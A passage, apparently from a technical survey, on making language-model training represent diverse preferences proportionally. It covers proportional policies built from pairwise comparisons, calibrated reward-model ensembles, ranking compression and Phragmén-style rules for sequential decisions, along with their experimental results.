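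u_k / (u_k + 1 − w_k) ≤ (1 + w_k) / 2

The simpler limit on the right is loose, since it would allow a group of 20% to get 60% of the answers. The limit on the left is often much tighter, and is exactly 20% for the 20% who favour C in the original example.

They can reach it by ranking A second and B last, which lowers B's bound from 0.55 to 0.35 and raises C's probability from 16.7% to 20%. But the probability of B, their real second choice, falls from 46% to 35%, while that of A, which they like least, rises from 37.5% to 45%. If A is worth 0 to them and C is worth 1, lying helps them only if B is worth less than about 0.31. The requirement does not count this loss because it measures influence solely by how often a group gets its favourite.

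### Proportion or compromise

A rule can't be proportional and also always pick the Condorcet winner. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, A is the Condorcet winner and must get everything, but proportionality requires B to get something. To let developers choose a point in between, Kim and colleagues add a setting, called s here, that sharpens the policy:

π(yᵢ) ∝ uᵢ × e^(s × uᵢ)

At s = 0, this is the original policy. As s grows, probability concentrates on the response with the highest bound, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. At s = 10, the probabilities in the example are 23% for A, 76% for B and 1% for C.

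Choosing B may be fairer, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while 55% of people rank A last. The table shows each group's average satisfaction for two possible values of a second choice, with a first choice worth 1 and a last choice worth 0.

| | The 45% who favour A | The 35% who favour B | The 20% who favour C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second choice worth 0.8: always B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
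| Second choice worth 0.8: proportional policy | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Second choice worth 0.3: always B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Second choice worth 0.3: proportional policy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

If a second choice is worth more than about 0.69, every group, including those proportionality should protect, is better off when the model always gives B than under the proportional policy. If a second choice is worth only 0.3, always giving B leaves the 45% much worse off than the proportional policy would. The Nash lottery would always choose B at 0.8 and mix in some A at 0.3, but it needs numerical utilities, which pairwise comparisons don't supply.

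Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers only first choices, and they leave lower-ranked preferences to future work. For now, the method best suits questions on which people find other groups' answers nearly worthless, and it is a poor choice when a good compromise exists.

### Tests on films and a small language model

Kim and colleagues first tested the policy on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. They sampled 100,000 pairwise comparisons, trained each method on them, and repeated this 50 times. The win rate is how often a random person prefers the method's film to one drawn uniformly at random. To get the proportionality score, they divided the probability that the method picks each film by the share of people who rank that film first, then took the lowest ratio across the 20 films.

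RLHF had a win rate of 0.778 and NLHF 0.771, but both had a proportionality score of 0. The new policy had a win rate of 0.599 and a proportionality score of 0.487, so even the worst-served group got almost half its share. The bounds averaged 0.189 per film, which implies a guarantee of only 0.26, so the policy did better than its worst case. A group that misreported raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF, and less than 0.1 under the new policy with s = 1.

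The win rate is lower largely because the model is designed to answer in proportion. Always choosing the film with the best average record in comparisons maximises the win rate, so any policy that gives minorities their share will score lower.

Language models are harder, because nobody can list every response and look up its worst comparison. Kim and colleagues therefore train in two stages. A "selector" learns to identify, for each response, the rival against which it does worst, which gives an estimate of the bound. The language model then learns to match the policy calculated from those estimates. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, using three simulated populations:

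- For colours, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours, and the model answered ten questions about its favourite colour.
- For expertise, 80% of the population preferred answers that an elementary school student could follow, and 20% preferred answers for a PhD student.
- For style, 80% preferred friendly answers and 20% preferred unfriendly ones.

The table compares the new policy at s = 0 with RLHF for films and with DPO for the language model. DPO trains directly on the comparisons. For the language model, the win rate is against the original model's answers.

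| Test | New policy: win rate | New policy: proportionality | Standard method: win rate | Standard method: proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.599 | 0.487 | 0.778 | 0 |
| Colours | 0.616 | 0.088 | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761 | 0.143 | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 | 0.501 | 0.848 | 0.379 |

The language model fell far short of the theory. With ten colours, the exact policy guarantees at least 0.2, but the trained model scored 0.088. On expertise, where there are two kinds of answer, the exact policy would score 1, but the trained model scored 0.143, hardly better than DPO. If the minority was the group that lost out, it got PhD-level answers about 3% of the time instead of 20%.

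Part of the gap may come from measurement. For colours, the researchers could read the probability of each answer directly from the model. For expertise and style, they had GPT-4.1 classify the answers, and they say its errors made the results less clear. Training also kept the model close to its original version, which moves its answers away from the target. The researchers describe measuring proportionality in language models as an open problem and their findings as initial evidence that the method scales. The experiments therefore support the method for a fixed list of options, but they don't yet show that it can make a chatbot proportional.

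### Separating variety from loyalty to the reference model

Slocum and colleagues take a different route, which keeps the reward model and changes the penalty. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits β into two settings, one for keeping the answers varied and one for keeping them close to the reference model. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward + α × entropy(policy) − β × cross-entropy(policy, reference)

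Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its answers. Cross-entropy is high when the policy gives answers that the reference model considers unlikely. (This α is a setting, unrelated to the level of proportionality above.) If a share p of people prefers response A to response B, the best policy gives

π(A)/π(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β restores standard RLHF. At α = 1, the method uses the population's odds unchanged, and a small β limits the reference model's influence. When 60% of people prefer A but the reference model gives B nine times as often, Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives A about 55% of the time, compared with 14% under standard RLHF with β = 1.

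With more than two responses, the method is proportional only if a single set of scores can explain everyone's choices, which isn't possible in the example with A, B and C. At α = 1, with a reference model that favours no response, the method gives A 27%, B 51% and C 22%. The supporters of A get 0.60 of their share, compared with 0.83 under Kim and colleagues' policy. They get less because the reward model has already reduced the comparisons to Borda-like scores, and changing the penalty afterwards can't recover the information those scores leave out.

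In experiments with Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model, Slocum and colleagues mainly tested whether Soft Preference Learning produces varied answers without making them worse. Developers usually add variety by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities of each successive word. This soon produces nonsense, because every unlikely word makes the rest of the answer worse. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers, and it kept the text mostly intelligible at settings where ordinary temperature did not.

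In one test, the researchers collected 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz about political views. GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each response agreed with the statement. When α was twice β, the responses showed a wider range of positions than under standard DPO, but the researchers did not compare this range with the range of opinion in any population.

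Training for variety can also make a single answer less likely to be correct. Slocum and colleagues tested the models on grade-school maths problems. With α at 1.1 times β, the model solved 58% of the hardest problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 49% for standard DPO. But on problems of medium difficulty, a single attempt succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 9.0% for standard DPO.

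The settings that worked well were also far from proportional. Doubling a β of 0.1 gives α = 0.2. If 60% of people prefer A and the reference model favours neither answer, the policy then gives A 88% of the time. That is better for the minority than standard training, which gives A 98% of the time.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

A more fundamental problem is that a group's preferences can run in a circle, even if each person's are consistent. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. Fitting each one requires a score difference of ln 2, about 0.69, so the three differences would have to add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a circle always add up to zero.

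*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how this affects reward models. "Representation" here means the features that a reward model uses to tell responses apart, not the representation of people. If the features are too coarse to distinguish A from C, for example, the model must predict that people split 50/50 between them, although two-thirds prefer C. With finer features, the model can distinguish all three responses, but no scores can fit the circle of majority preferences.

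Dong and colleagues proved that the reward model's avoidable error is the sum of these two. Richer features reduce the error from confusing responses with each other but tend to increase the error from circular preferences. In their tests on simulated data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. They also proved that training the features and the scores together does not reliably reach the lowest total, and that DPO has the same problem.

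This result concerns how well a reward model predicts comparisons, not how fairly a policy treats people. If three equal groups create the circle, the best scores are all equal. With a neutral reference model, the policy then gives each response a third of the time, which is exactly proportional. Suppose instead that 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. With these unequal groups, the preferences still form a circle, but the methods disagree.

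| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| RLHF without a penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| NLHF | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Policy based on the bounds | 40% | 35% | 25% |

NLHF mixes all three responses in the circle, but it gives C more probability than B, although B has more supporters, because its probabilities depend on the margins of victory between responses and not on how many people favour each one. The policy of Kim and colleagues is exact in this case because each response's worst support equals its share of first choices. It uses the comparisons directly, so it doesn't have to fit a single set of scores to the circle. A developer who knows each rater's group can also avoid the circle by training a separate reward model for each group, since each group's own ranking is consistent.

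## Training several models that together mirror a population

A developer with several models can give each one its own consistent preferences, so that differences between the models reflect disagreements in the population. One model per person would represent everyone but cost far too much, so developers need to know how few models can represent a population and what is lost by using fewer.

### Matching the split on every pair

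Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a standard for an ensemble of reward models, called pairwise calibration. For every prompt and every pair of responses, the combined weight of the models that score one response higher should equal the share of people who prefer it. The error is the squared gap, averaged over prompts and pairs:

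error = average of (ensemble's share − people's share)²

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. A single reward model has to score one of them higher, so the ensemble's share for A is either 100% or 0%. Choosing 100% gives the smaller error, (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. With three equally weighted models, two can score A higher, which reduces the error to (0.667 − 0.7)², or about 0.001. Two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would match this pair exactly. Matching every pair at once is harder, because each model needs a consistent ranking and keeps the same weight for every prompt.

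An ordinary reward model can also predict a 70/30 split from the difference between its scores. Halpern and colleagues count only which response scores higher, because a policy trained with a weak penalty gives the higher-scoring response almost every time. This does little harm in an ensemble, because each policy can favour a different response while the ensemble's weights preserve the split.

An ensemble can match the population's split on every pair of options and still contain no model that shares a large group's first choice. This is because pairwise comparisons don't reveal first choices, as Kim and colleagues proved. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

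### How many models it takes

For a prompt with m responses, there is always a perfectly calibrated ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 models, or 46 models for ten responses. But Halpern and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find one, even for a single prompt and with exact knowledge of how people split on every pair of responses. A builder who needs an efficient method therefore has to accept some calibration error.

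Accepting an error of ε makes the ensemble much smaller: 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, are enough.

| Typical gap between the ensemble and the population | Error (ε) | Models that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 0.04 | 7 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.01 | 25 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.0025 | 100 |

The proof starts with k people picked at random, each given a reward model with exactly their preferences. If a share p of the population prefers response A, the sample's share has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one sample must do as well as the average, so some ensemble has an error no larger than that. Its size doesn't depend on the number of people, prompts or responses. But nobody can observe a person's complete preferences, so the proof doesn't show how to build the ensemble.

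A small group can have no influence even when the average error is low. If 10% of people disagree with everyone else on every pair, a single model that follows the other 90% has an error of 0.01. A builder who wants to include that group has to aim for an error well below 0.01, which may take many more than 25 models.

Some models in a calibrated ensemble may hold extreme views, and Halpern and colleagues show that a builder can remove them at a limited cost. They score each model by how often it disagrees with a random person about a random pair. A model is an outlier if its score exceeds

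c × (lowest score any model could achieve) + (c + 1) × √ε

The builder chooses the multiplier c, which must be at least 2. Outliers hold at most 1/(c − 1) of the total weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))².

The guarantee is useful when people agree about most things. Suppose they agree on 96% of pairs and split evenly on the other 4%. The best single model then disagrees with a random person 2% of the time and has an error of 0.01. With ε = 0.0001 and c = 20, an outlier is a model that disagrees with people more than 61% of the time, and the error after pruning is at most 0.004. If people instead split 70/30 on every pair, even the best single model disagrees with a random person 30% of the time. At c = 3, an outlier would have to disagree with people more than 90% of the time, and the upper bound on the error after pruning would be at least 0.25, compared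 with an error of 0.09 for the best single model.

Pruning also removes models based on unpopularity rather than harm, so it could discard a model that represents a small religious minority and keep one that gives dangerous answers on a single rare topic.

### Building an ensemble one model at a time

Halpern and colleagues' training method requires data that records how several people's judgments split on each pair, not only the majority's verdict. The data doesn't have to identify those people.

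1. Train a reward model to predict the share of people who prefer each response.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's share from the people's share.
3. Train another reward model on these remaining errors, leaving the existing models unchanged.
4. Recalculate all the weights to make the overall error as small as possible.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error on held-out data stops falling or the ensemble reaches a set size.

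If 70% of people prefer A and the first model favours A, the ensemble overstates A's support by 30 points, so training pushes the next model towards B on that pair. Training of later models therefore concentrates on the pairs that the ensemble gets most wrong. The method is not guaranteed to find the best ensemble, and each new model requires another training run.

The researchers trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model.

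| Dataset | Pairs | Judgements per pair | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The baseline for the ensembles was an imaginary single model that always ranks the majority's choice higher. This is a demanding comparison, because no real model could predict every majority correctly. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than the baseline on new prompts, and the improvement levelled off at around six models. The judgements in one dataset, PersonalLLM, came from ten other reward models, so only the remaining three datasets reflect human disagreement.

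With so few judgements per pair, the measured error can't reach zero. If the true split is 70/30 and four people judge the pair, the average squared difference between their split and the true one is 0.7 × 0.3/4, or about 0.05, so even an ensemble that matched the population exactly would appear to have that much error.

It is less certain that the models represent different outlooks. Each model ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed considerably, though less on the Reddit data. But reward models can differ for other reasons. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that disagreed despite identical training, because of limited data and randomness in training. In one example from Halpern and colleagues, the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, and five models ranked five different answers highest. All five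 answers were cautious and neutral, and they differed mainly in tone and emphasis. The researchers didn't train a language model on each reward model, so the reward models could only rank answers that one language model had already written. An outlook absent from those answers could not appear in the results, as with the missing religious replies that Zhang and colleagues found.

### Reducing many rankings to a few

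An average error can hide a large loss for one group, so a designer may prefer to set minimums that the ensemble must meet. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study minimums of this kind. They start with n people's complete rankings of the same responses and look for k rankings to represent them. Each of the k rankings stands for n/k people, so a group of t × n/k people has a claim to t of them. The paper defines three requirements:

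- **Positional proportionality:** if t × n/k people place a response in their top ℓ places, at least t of the k rankings must do so too.
- **Pairwise proportionality:** if t × n/k people rank one response above another, at least t of the k rankings must do so too.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions:** if t × n/k people rank the same set of responses above all others, in any order within the set, at least t of the k rankings must also put that set on top. This adapts the guarantee for solid coalitions in elections.

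In the paper's example, two people rank A-B-C, one ranks B-C-A and one ranks C-A-B. Two rankings must represent all four people, so any two people who agree on something have a claim to one of the two. The table shows the paper's three solutions, each meeting a different requirement, and a fourth that meets all three requirements.

| The two rankings | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
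| A-C-B and C-B-A | Yes | No | No |
| B-A-C and C-A-B | No | Yes | No |
| A-B-C and B-A-C | No | No | Yes |
| A-B-C and B-C-A | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A-C-B and C-B-A both place C above B, although three of the four people prefer B to C. Neither B-A-C nor C-A-B puts A first, although half the people do. A-B-C and B-A-C both put C last, although two people rank it first or second.

Halpern and colleagues proved that positional proportionality is always possible and that an algorithm can find a solution efficiently. The method calculates how many times each response must appear in the top places and fills a k-column table from the top row down. It then rearranges the entries within each row until every column is a complete ranking. Since each response stays in its row, the counts don't change.

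Proportionality for solid coalitions is also always possible. The proof treats a ranking as a path that starts at the empty set and adds one response at a time, so A-B-C passes through {A} and {A, B}. Each person sends k/n units of flow along their path. A standard result about networks shows that this fractional flow can be converted into k whole paths, which are the k rankings, while keeping every set at or above its required minimum.

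Pairwise proportionality can be impossible whenever there are k ≥ 2 output rankings and at least k + 2 people. The paper's smallest counterexample has four people, two output rankings and 24 responses. An exhaustive search found no counterexample for four people and two rankings with up to seven responses, so failures may be rare in small cases. This impossibility does not rule out perfectly calibrated ensembles, which may need many more models and unequal weights.

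A weaker pairwise guarantee is easy to meet but has little value, because rankings that resemble nobody's views can satisfy it. Using any ranking for half the places and its reverse for the other half gives every pairwise preference about half of its share.

Halpern and colleagues proved that k rankings can meet all three requirements at once if the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. This might be true of preferences about the length of an answer. In general, though, copying the rankings of k real people isn't enough. In one case with four people and six responses, no two people's rankings meet even one of the requirements.

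For now, these results can guide what a designer asks for. They assume complete rankings, but most raters compare only a few pairs. A developer would also still have to train reward models that reproduce the chosen rankings on new prompts.

### Starting from groups of people

An older approach finds groups first and gives each its own reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best explains all of that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated users of two kinds, the method sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

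They then train one language model, improving it at each step for whichever group it currently serves worst, so a group's size doesn't affect its influence. A developer who wants proportional shares could instead train a policy for each group and weight the policies by group size.

In experiments where one kind of user outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42%, which is worse than guessing. A language model trained on that mix beat the original model by the minority's standards in 45% to 46% of comparisons across three tests. Training on equal numbers of both kinds raised this to between 52% and 54%, and MaxMin-RLHF raised it to between 56% and 60%. Much of the gain therefore came from balancing the data, which simple reweighting can also do. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the answers to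 only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The method also depends on having enough data from the minority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) points out that if the worst-served group is rare in the data, estimates of its preferences are inaccurate. It proposes learning traits that groups share, so that data from larger groups can improve the estimate for a small one.

An and Du describe newer methods that infer hidden types of people while training a policy for each type. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) warns that such methods lack guarantees and need extra assumptions to identify the types. Pairwise calibration avoids those assumptions because it doesn't try to recover the real groups. But nobody can say whom each model represents, so a group that feels ignored has no model of its own to inspect.

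In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), the designer chooses which communities to represent. The system uses six small language models fine-tuned on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each small model comments on the user's question. A larger model can then summarise all the comments, follow the one that best fits a requested perspective, or calculate separate answer probabilities for each comment. In the last case, the system averages the probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

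The researchers compared the answers with international opinion surveys, using a distance measure that is zero for a perfect match. For the standard version of ChatGPT, the community models reduced the average distance from 0.435 to 0.316. Across the models tested, the improvement was largest for the United States, at 26%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9%, which is consistent with the training text coming mainly from American sources. Adding a model trained on African cultural norms reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7% on average. A developer can therefore add a missing community without retraining everything else.

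Even with correct weights, a community model may misrepresent its community. A model trained on left-leaning news learns to write like journalists, which may not be what left-leaning people want from a chatbot. The developer also has to decide who may add a community, since a hateful group could train a model too.

### Choosing among existing models

A developer can also assemble a set from models that other companies have already trained. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 37,109 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They grouped the votes by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). A maximal lottery, the rule that NLHF also follows, gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall. Some language groups were much less satisfied with it than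 others.

A robust lottery instead maximises the win rate in the group where the lottery does worst, against the strongest rival there. It spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, robust lotteries raised the worst-served group's win rate and slightly lowered the best-served group's. Their win rates were also more stable, differing by about 2 percentage points between training and test votes, compared with 6 for the maximal lottery. The calculation is a linear program, so a developer can add limits on cost or speed.

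The votes date from mid-2025, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Some of the differences between groups are also based on very little data. For the five pairs of models that divided the groups most, two randomly drawn groups had opposite preferences 42% to 47% of the time. But the most divisive pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, received only 17 votes in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese.

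Like MaxMin-RLHF, a robust lottery protects the worst-off group regardless of group size. English prompts account for 71% of the votes, but the method is not designed to give English speakers' favourite model 71% of the requests. A proportional version would draw each group's favourite with a probability equal to the group's share. If the system can detect the language of the prompt, it can send each request to the model that speakers of that language prefer. A lottery is more useful when the system can't identify a user's group.

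### Putting a set of models to use

Once a developer has a set of models, it can draw one for each request, show several answers, or let the user choose.

| Deployment | Models that run per request | Role of the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one model | One | Set how often each model answers | Each user sees one outlook |
| Show several answers | All | None, unless the system displays them | Cost and length |
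| Let the user choose | One | None | Users may hear only their own side |

Drawing a model at random is the only option that makes the frequency of answers proportional without further work. Halpern and colleagues recommend this method for creative work, such as stories and images, where variety is valuable in itself. The system should draw one model per conversation, because a chatbot that changes its outlook between messages would be incoherent. Every model must meet the same safety rules.

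Showing several answers suits advice and policy questions, where users benefit from seeing the disagreement, but showing them without their weights can create false balance. Merging the answers into one saves users time but can leave out some views. In *Modular Pluralism*, the final response reflected only 51% of the community models' comments on average, and the larger model had added about a third of the sentences.

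Letting users choose a model gives members of a small group the same service as everyone else, which is better for them than a 5% share of the answers. This works best when the models have clear labels, such as those trained for named communities. The models in a pairwise-calibrated ensemble have no labels, so the developer would have to study each model's answers and describe it. Halpern and colleagues favour a small set partly because a separate model for every taste could create echo chambers. On highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these options.

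Running a set of models can take little more memory and computing than running one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports that ten separate reward models took up about 90 GB, and suggests sharing most of the network and giving each model only its own final layer. *POETS* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, with one shared network and a small add-on for each member, so the set needs barely more memory and computing than a single model. *POETS* uses its ensemble to search for better answers, not to represent people, but *Modular Pluralism* used the same kind of add-on to give its community models their outlooks.

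## Sharing out a long series of decisions

Some systems have to make one choice at a time for everybody, so they can't give each group its own model. Examples include a model that writes a city's public notices and a panel of raters who must agree on the best response to each training prompt. The designer can still divide influence over time by recording who got their way and letting that record affect the next decision.

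### Phragmén's rule, round by round

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) models a series of decisions as rounds with the same voters throughout. Each round has its own list of options. Every voter approves the options they like, and a voting rule picks one option.

One such rule adapts the method that Phragmén proposed in 1894. Each decision creates a load of 1, which its supporters carry between them. For every option, the rule calculates the level to which its supporters' loads would rise:

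level = (supporters' total load so far + 1) / number of supporters

The calculation excludes supporters who already carry more than this level, so they take on nothing. The rule then picks the option with the lowest level, which favours people who have won less often.

Suppose ten voters decide in each round whether an answer should contain emojis. Six are always against and four are always for.

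| Round | Level without emojis | Level with emojis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | No emojis |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | Emojis |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No emojis |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie, here broken against emojis |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Emojis |

The split is three to two, and it would be the same if the tie had been broken the other way. Everyone now has a load of 0.5, so the pattern repeats.

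A lottery that favoured emojis 40% of the time would give the same split on average. But over 20 rounds, Phragmén's rule gives the four voters eight decisions, while the lottery has a 5% chance of giving them four or fewer.

### What agreement earns

Chandak and colleagues proved that the rule satisfies strong proportional justified representation (they later dropped "strong" from the name), which extends the committee guarantee to a series of decisions. If a group makes up a share α of the voters and agrees on some option in a share β of the rounds, at least one member approves the decision in at least α × β of all the rounds, rounded down to a whole number. Over 100 rounds, a group with 40% of the voters gets at least 40 such decisions if it always agrees, and at least 20 if it agrees half the time.

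The emoji voters illustrate the proof. Suppose the four had won only one of the five rounds. Their combined load would be at most 1, so choosing emojis would never have raised them above (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5 each. Because the rule picks the option with the lowest level, no decision could have pushed the other six above 0.5 each, or 3 in total. But those six would have had to carry four decisions, a load of 4, which is a contradiction.

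AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives the example of five friends who choose an outing every week for five weeks. Two of them agree in only three of those weeks. As 40% of the group, they have a claim to 40% of three outings, which rounds down to one. No rule can always give such a pair 40% of all five outings, because voters can belong to many overlapping groups with different favourites, and one decision can't satisfy them all.

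As in committee elections, a decision counts as a win for a group if any one member approves of it. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, six of ten voters agree on an option in each of ten rounds, but each approves of only five of the resulting decisions. Two other rules, adapted from the method of equal shares and proportional approval voting (PAV), can guarantee a full share to at least one member, but they require more information in advance.

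| Rule | What it must know in advance | Groups that agree in every round | Groups that agree in some rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phragmén | Nothing | Full share, counted across members | Reduced share, counted across members |
| Equal shares | The number of rounds | Full share for at least one member | No guarantee |
| PAV | Every vote in every round | Full share for at least one member | Reduced share for at least one member |

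Equal shares can fail badly when a group agrees only at the start. Suppose 100 people make ten decisions. For seven rounds, 70 of them want one option and 30 want another. In the last three rounds the 70 still agree, but the 30 all want different things. Each voter has a budget of 1 and each decision costs 10. The 70 can always pay less per person, so they win the first seven rounds and run out of money. The 30 still have their whole budgets but can't pool them because they no longer agree, and the usual ways of filling the remaining rounds give those to the 70 as well. Phragmén's rule guarantees the 30 at least two decisions. It is also the most practical of the three rules for a chatbot, because the developer doesn't know how many requests will come or what they will be.

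### Training prompts as rounds

A rule of this kind could implement Peters's proposal to treat each training prompt as a round. The reward model would then learn from the rule's choices. Raters often rank responses instead of approving them, and *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends guarantees of proportionality across rounds to rankings.

The data must record who gave each judgement, and several raters must judge the same prompts. But in practice each rater sees only a few prompts, and missed prompts distort the loads. Suppose ten raters each carry a load of 100 after 1,000 prompts, and two newcomers join with a load of zero. If the two always want one response and the ten always want another, the newcomers win the next 200 prompts. The developer could avoid this by starting newcomers at the average load.

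*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes another solution, which is to train a delegate on each voter's past approvals and have it vote when that person is absent. The developer should then check both the delegates' accuracy and how well they preserve the overall pattern of opinion. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) found that models with similar accuracy at predicting individual votes can differ substantially in how well they preserve that pattern.

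The record should exclude prompts that have a right answer. Otherwise, a rater who often picked wrong answers would lose those rounds, carry little load, and so gain influence over later rounds.

Peters also asks whether proportionality might be lost when the developer fits the reward model or runs reinforcement learning. The arithmetic of standard RLHF suggests that it would. Suppose the rule favours emojis on 40% of prompts, and nothing in a prompt indicates which way the decision went. The reward model then learns from a 60/40 split, exactly as it would from the raw comparisons. At the usual penalty strengths, training would sharpen that split until emojis almost disappeared. The rule therefore protects the minority from being outvoted on every prompt, but not from this effect of training.

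A developer could preserve the shares by tying them to something the reward model can detect, for example by letting the emoji supporters decide about casual conversations and the others about formal ones. Or the developer could skip the merged reward model and hold the vote each time the system makes a decision.

### Learned models that vote for people

Holding a vote on every decision is practical only if people don't have to take part each time. In virtual democracy, a developer trains a model of each person's preferences and uses its predictions as that person's votes. Researchers have built prototypes for self-driving cars, kidney exchanges and food donations.

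*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for investment funds, whose managers vote at company meetings on their investors' behalf. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible took part. Under the proposal, a language model would predict each investor's vote, and the fund would weight these predicted votes by the size of each investment. The fund could then divide its own votes in proportion to the result or cast them all with the majority. Fulay and colleagues warn that the predictions might be less accurate for some groups than for others.

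Some earlier systems averaged people's models into one instead of letting them vote. Feffer and colleagues (2023) showed that the averaged model may almost never agree with the minority. Suppose 60% of people's models give emojis a score of −1 and 40% give them +1. The average is −0.2, and since only the sign matters, the system never uses emojis. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) restated this result as a theorem that, in the worst case, averaging gives a minority no agreement at all.

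They also found a better average for systems that rank items by a weighted sum of features. Their angular mean treats each person's weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's direction. If the items' features are spread evenly in all directions, a group that makes up a share α of the population agrees with at least a share α of the pairwise rankings in the long run.

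Two groups with opposite views are 180° apart. With a 60/40 split, the angular mean lies 72° from the majority and 108° from the minority. The share of pairs that two directions rank the same way is 1 − angle/180°, so the majority agrees with 60% of the mean's rankings and the minority with 40%. These rates match the groups' sizes, but much of the agreement is coincidence, because at 72° from the majority, most of the weight falls on features that neither group cares about.

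In tests on three real datasets, people's preferences were so similar that every method was proportional, including the ordinary average. When Baharav and colleagues selected data with more disagreement, the angular mean was much more proportional than the ordinary average, but a voting rule that could adapt to each batch of items did better still. A fixed formula has the advantage of treating identical cases alike. Under a rule that takes turns, two identical patients could get different priority for a kidney because their cases came up during different groups' turns.

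### The Moral Machine experiment

Chandak and colleagues tested virtual democracy on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car. The car must either stay in its lane or swerve, and each choice injures different people. Each respondent made only about 13 comparisons, too few to model individuals, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries. They also trained a pooled model on 100 comparisons from each country.

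The country models then made 100 decisions, each among 100 options on which countries disagreed strongly. Each model approved its top option. The researchers compared Phragmén's rule, equal shares, PAV and two older rules that aim at proportionality with three alternatives: taking turns, choosing the pooled model's top option, and approval voting, which picks the most approved option each time.

The pooled model and approval voting made the same choice in 84% of rounds, and both agreed less often with the five proportional rules. Those rules spread satisfaction much more equally between countries and left the least satisfied quarter better off. Training on equal amounts of data from every country therefore did not make the model proportional. AIhub describes the pooled model's advantage in average satisfaction as slight.

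Peters reports that Borda-style voting, which one early prototype used, also made majoritarian choices. The published experiment did not include a Borda rule, but Baharav and colleagues tested one and found that their angular mean was often more proportional than Borda on the data with more disagreement.

The experiment has two important limits. It gave every country one vote, whatever its population, and it treated each country as if its people agreed. The researchers also had to look for divisive options, because the countries mostly agreed about randomly chosen ones, and the choice of rule matters little when there is no lasting minority.

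A test on real ballots avoids some of these problems. Chandak and colleagues took votes from recent elections in California and Colorado, where each voter decides on many offices and ballot questions at once. PAV distributed satisfaction more equally than the method the elections used, with almost no loss of average satisfaction.

### Counting decisions or counting their value

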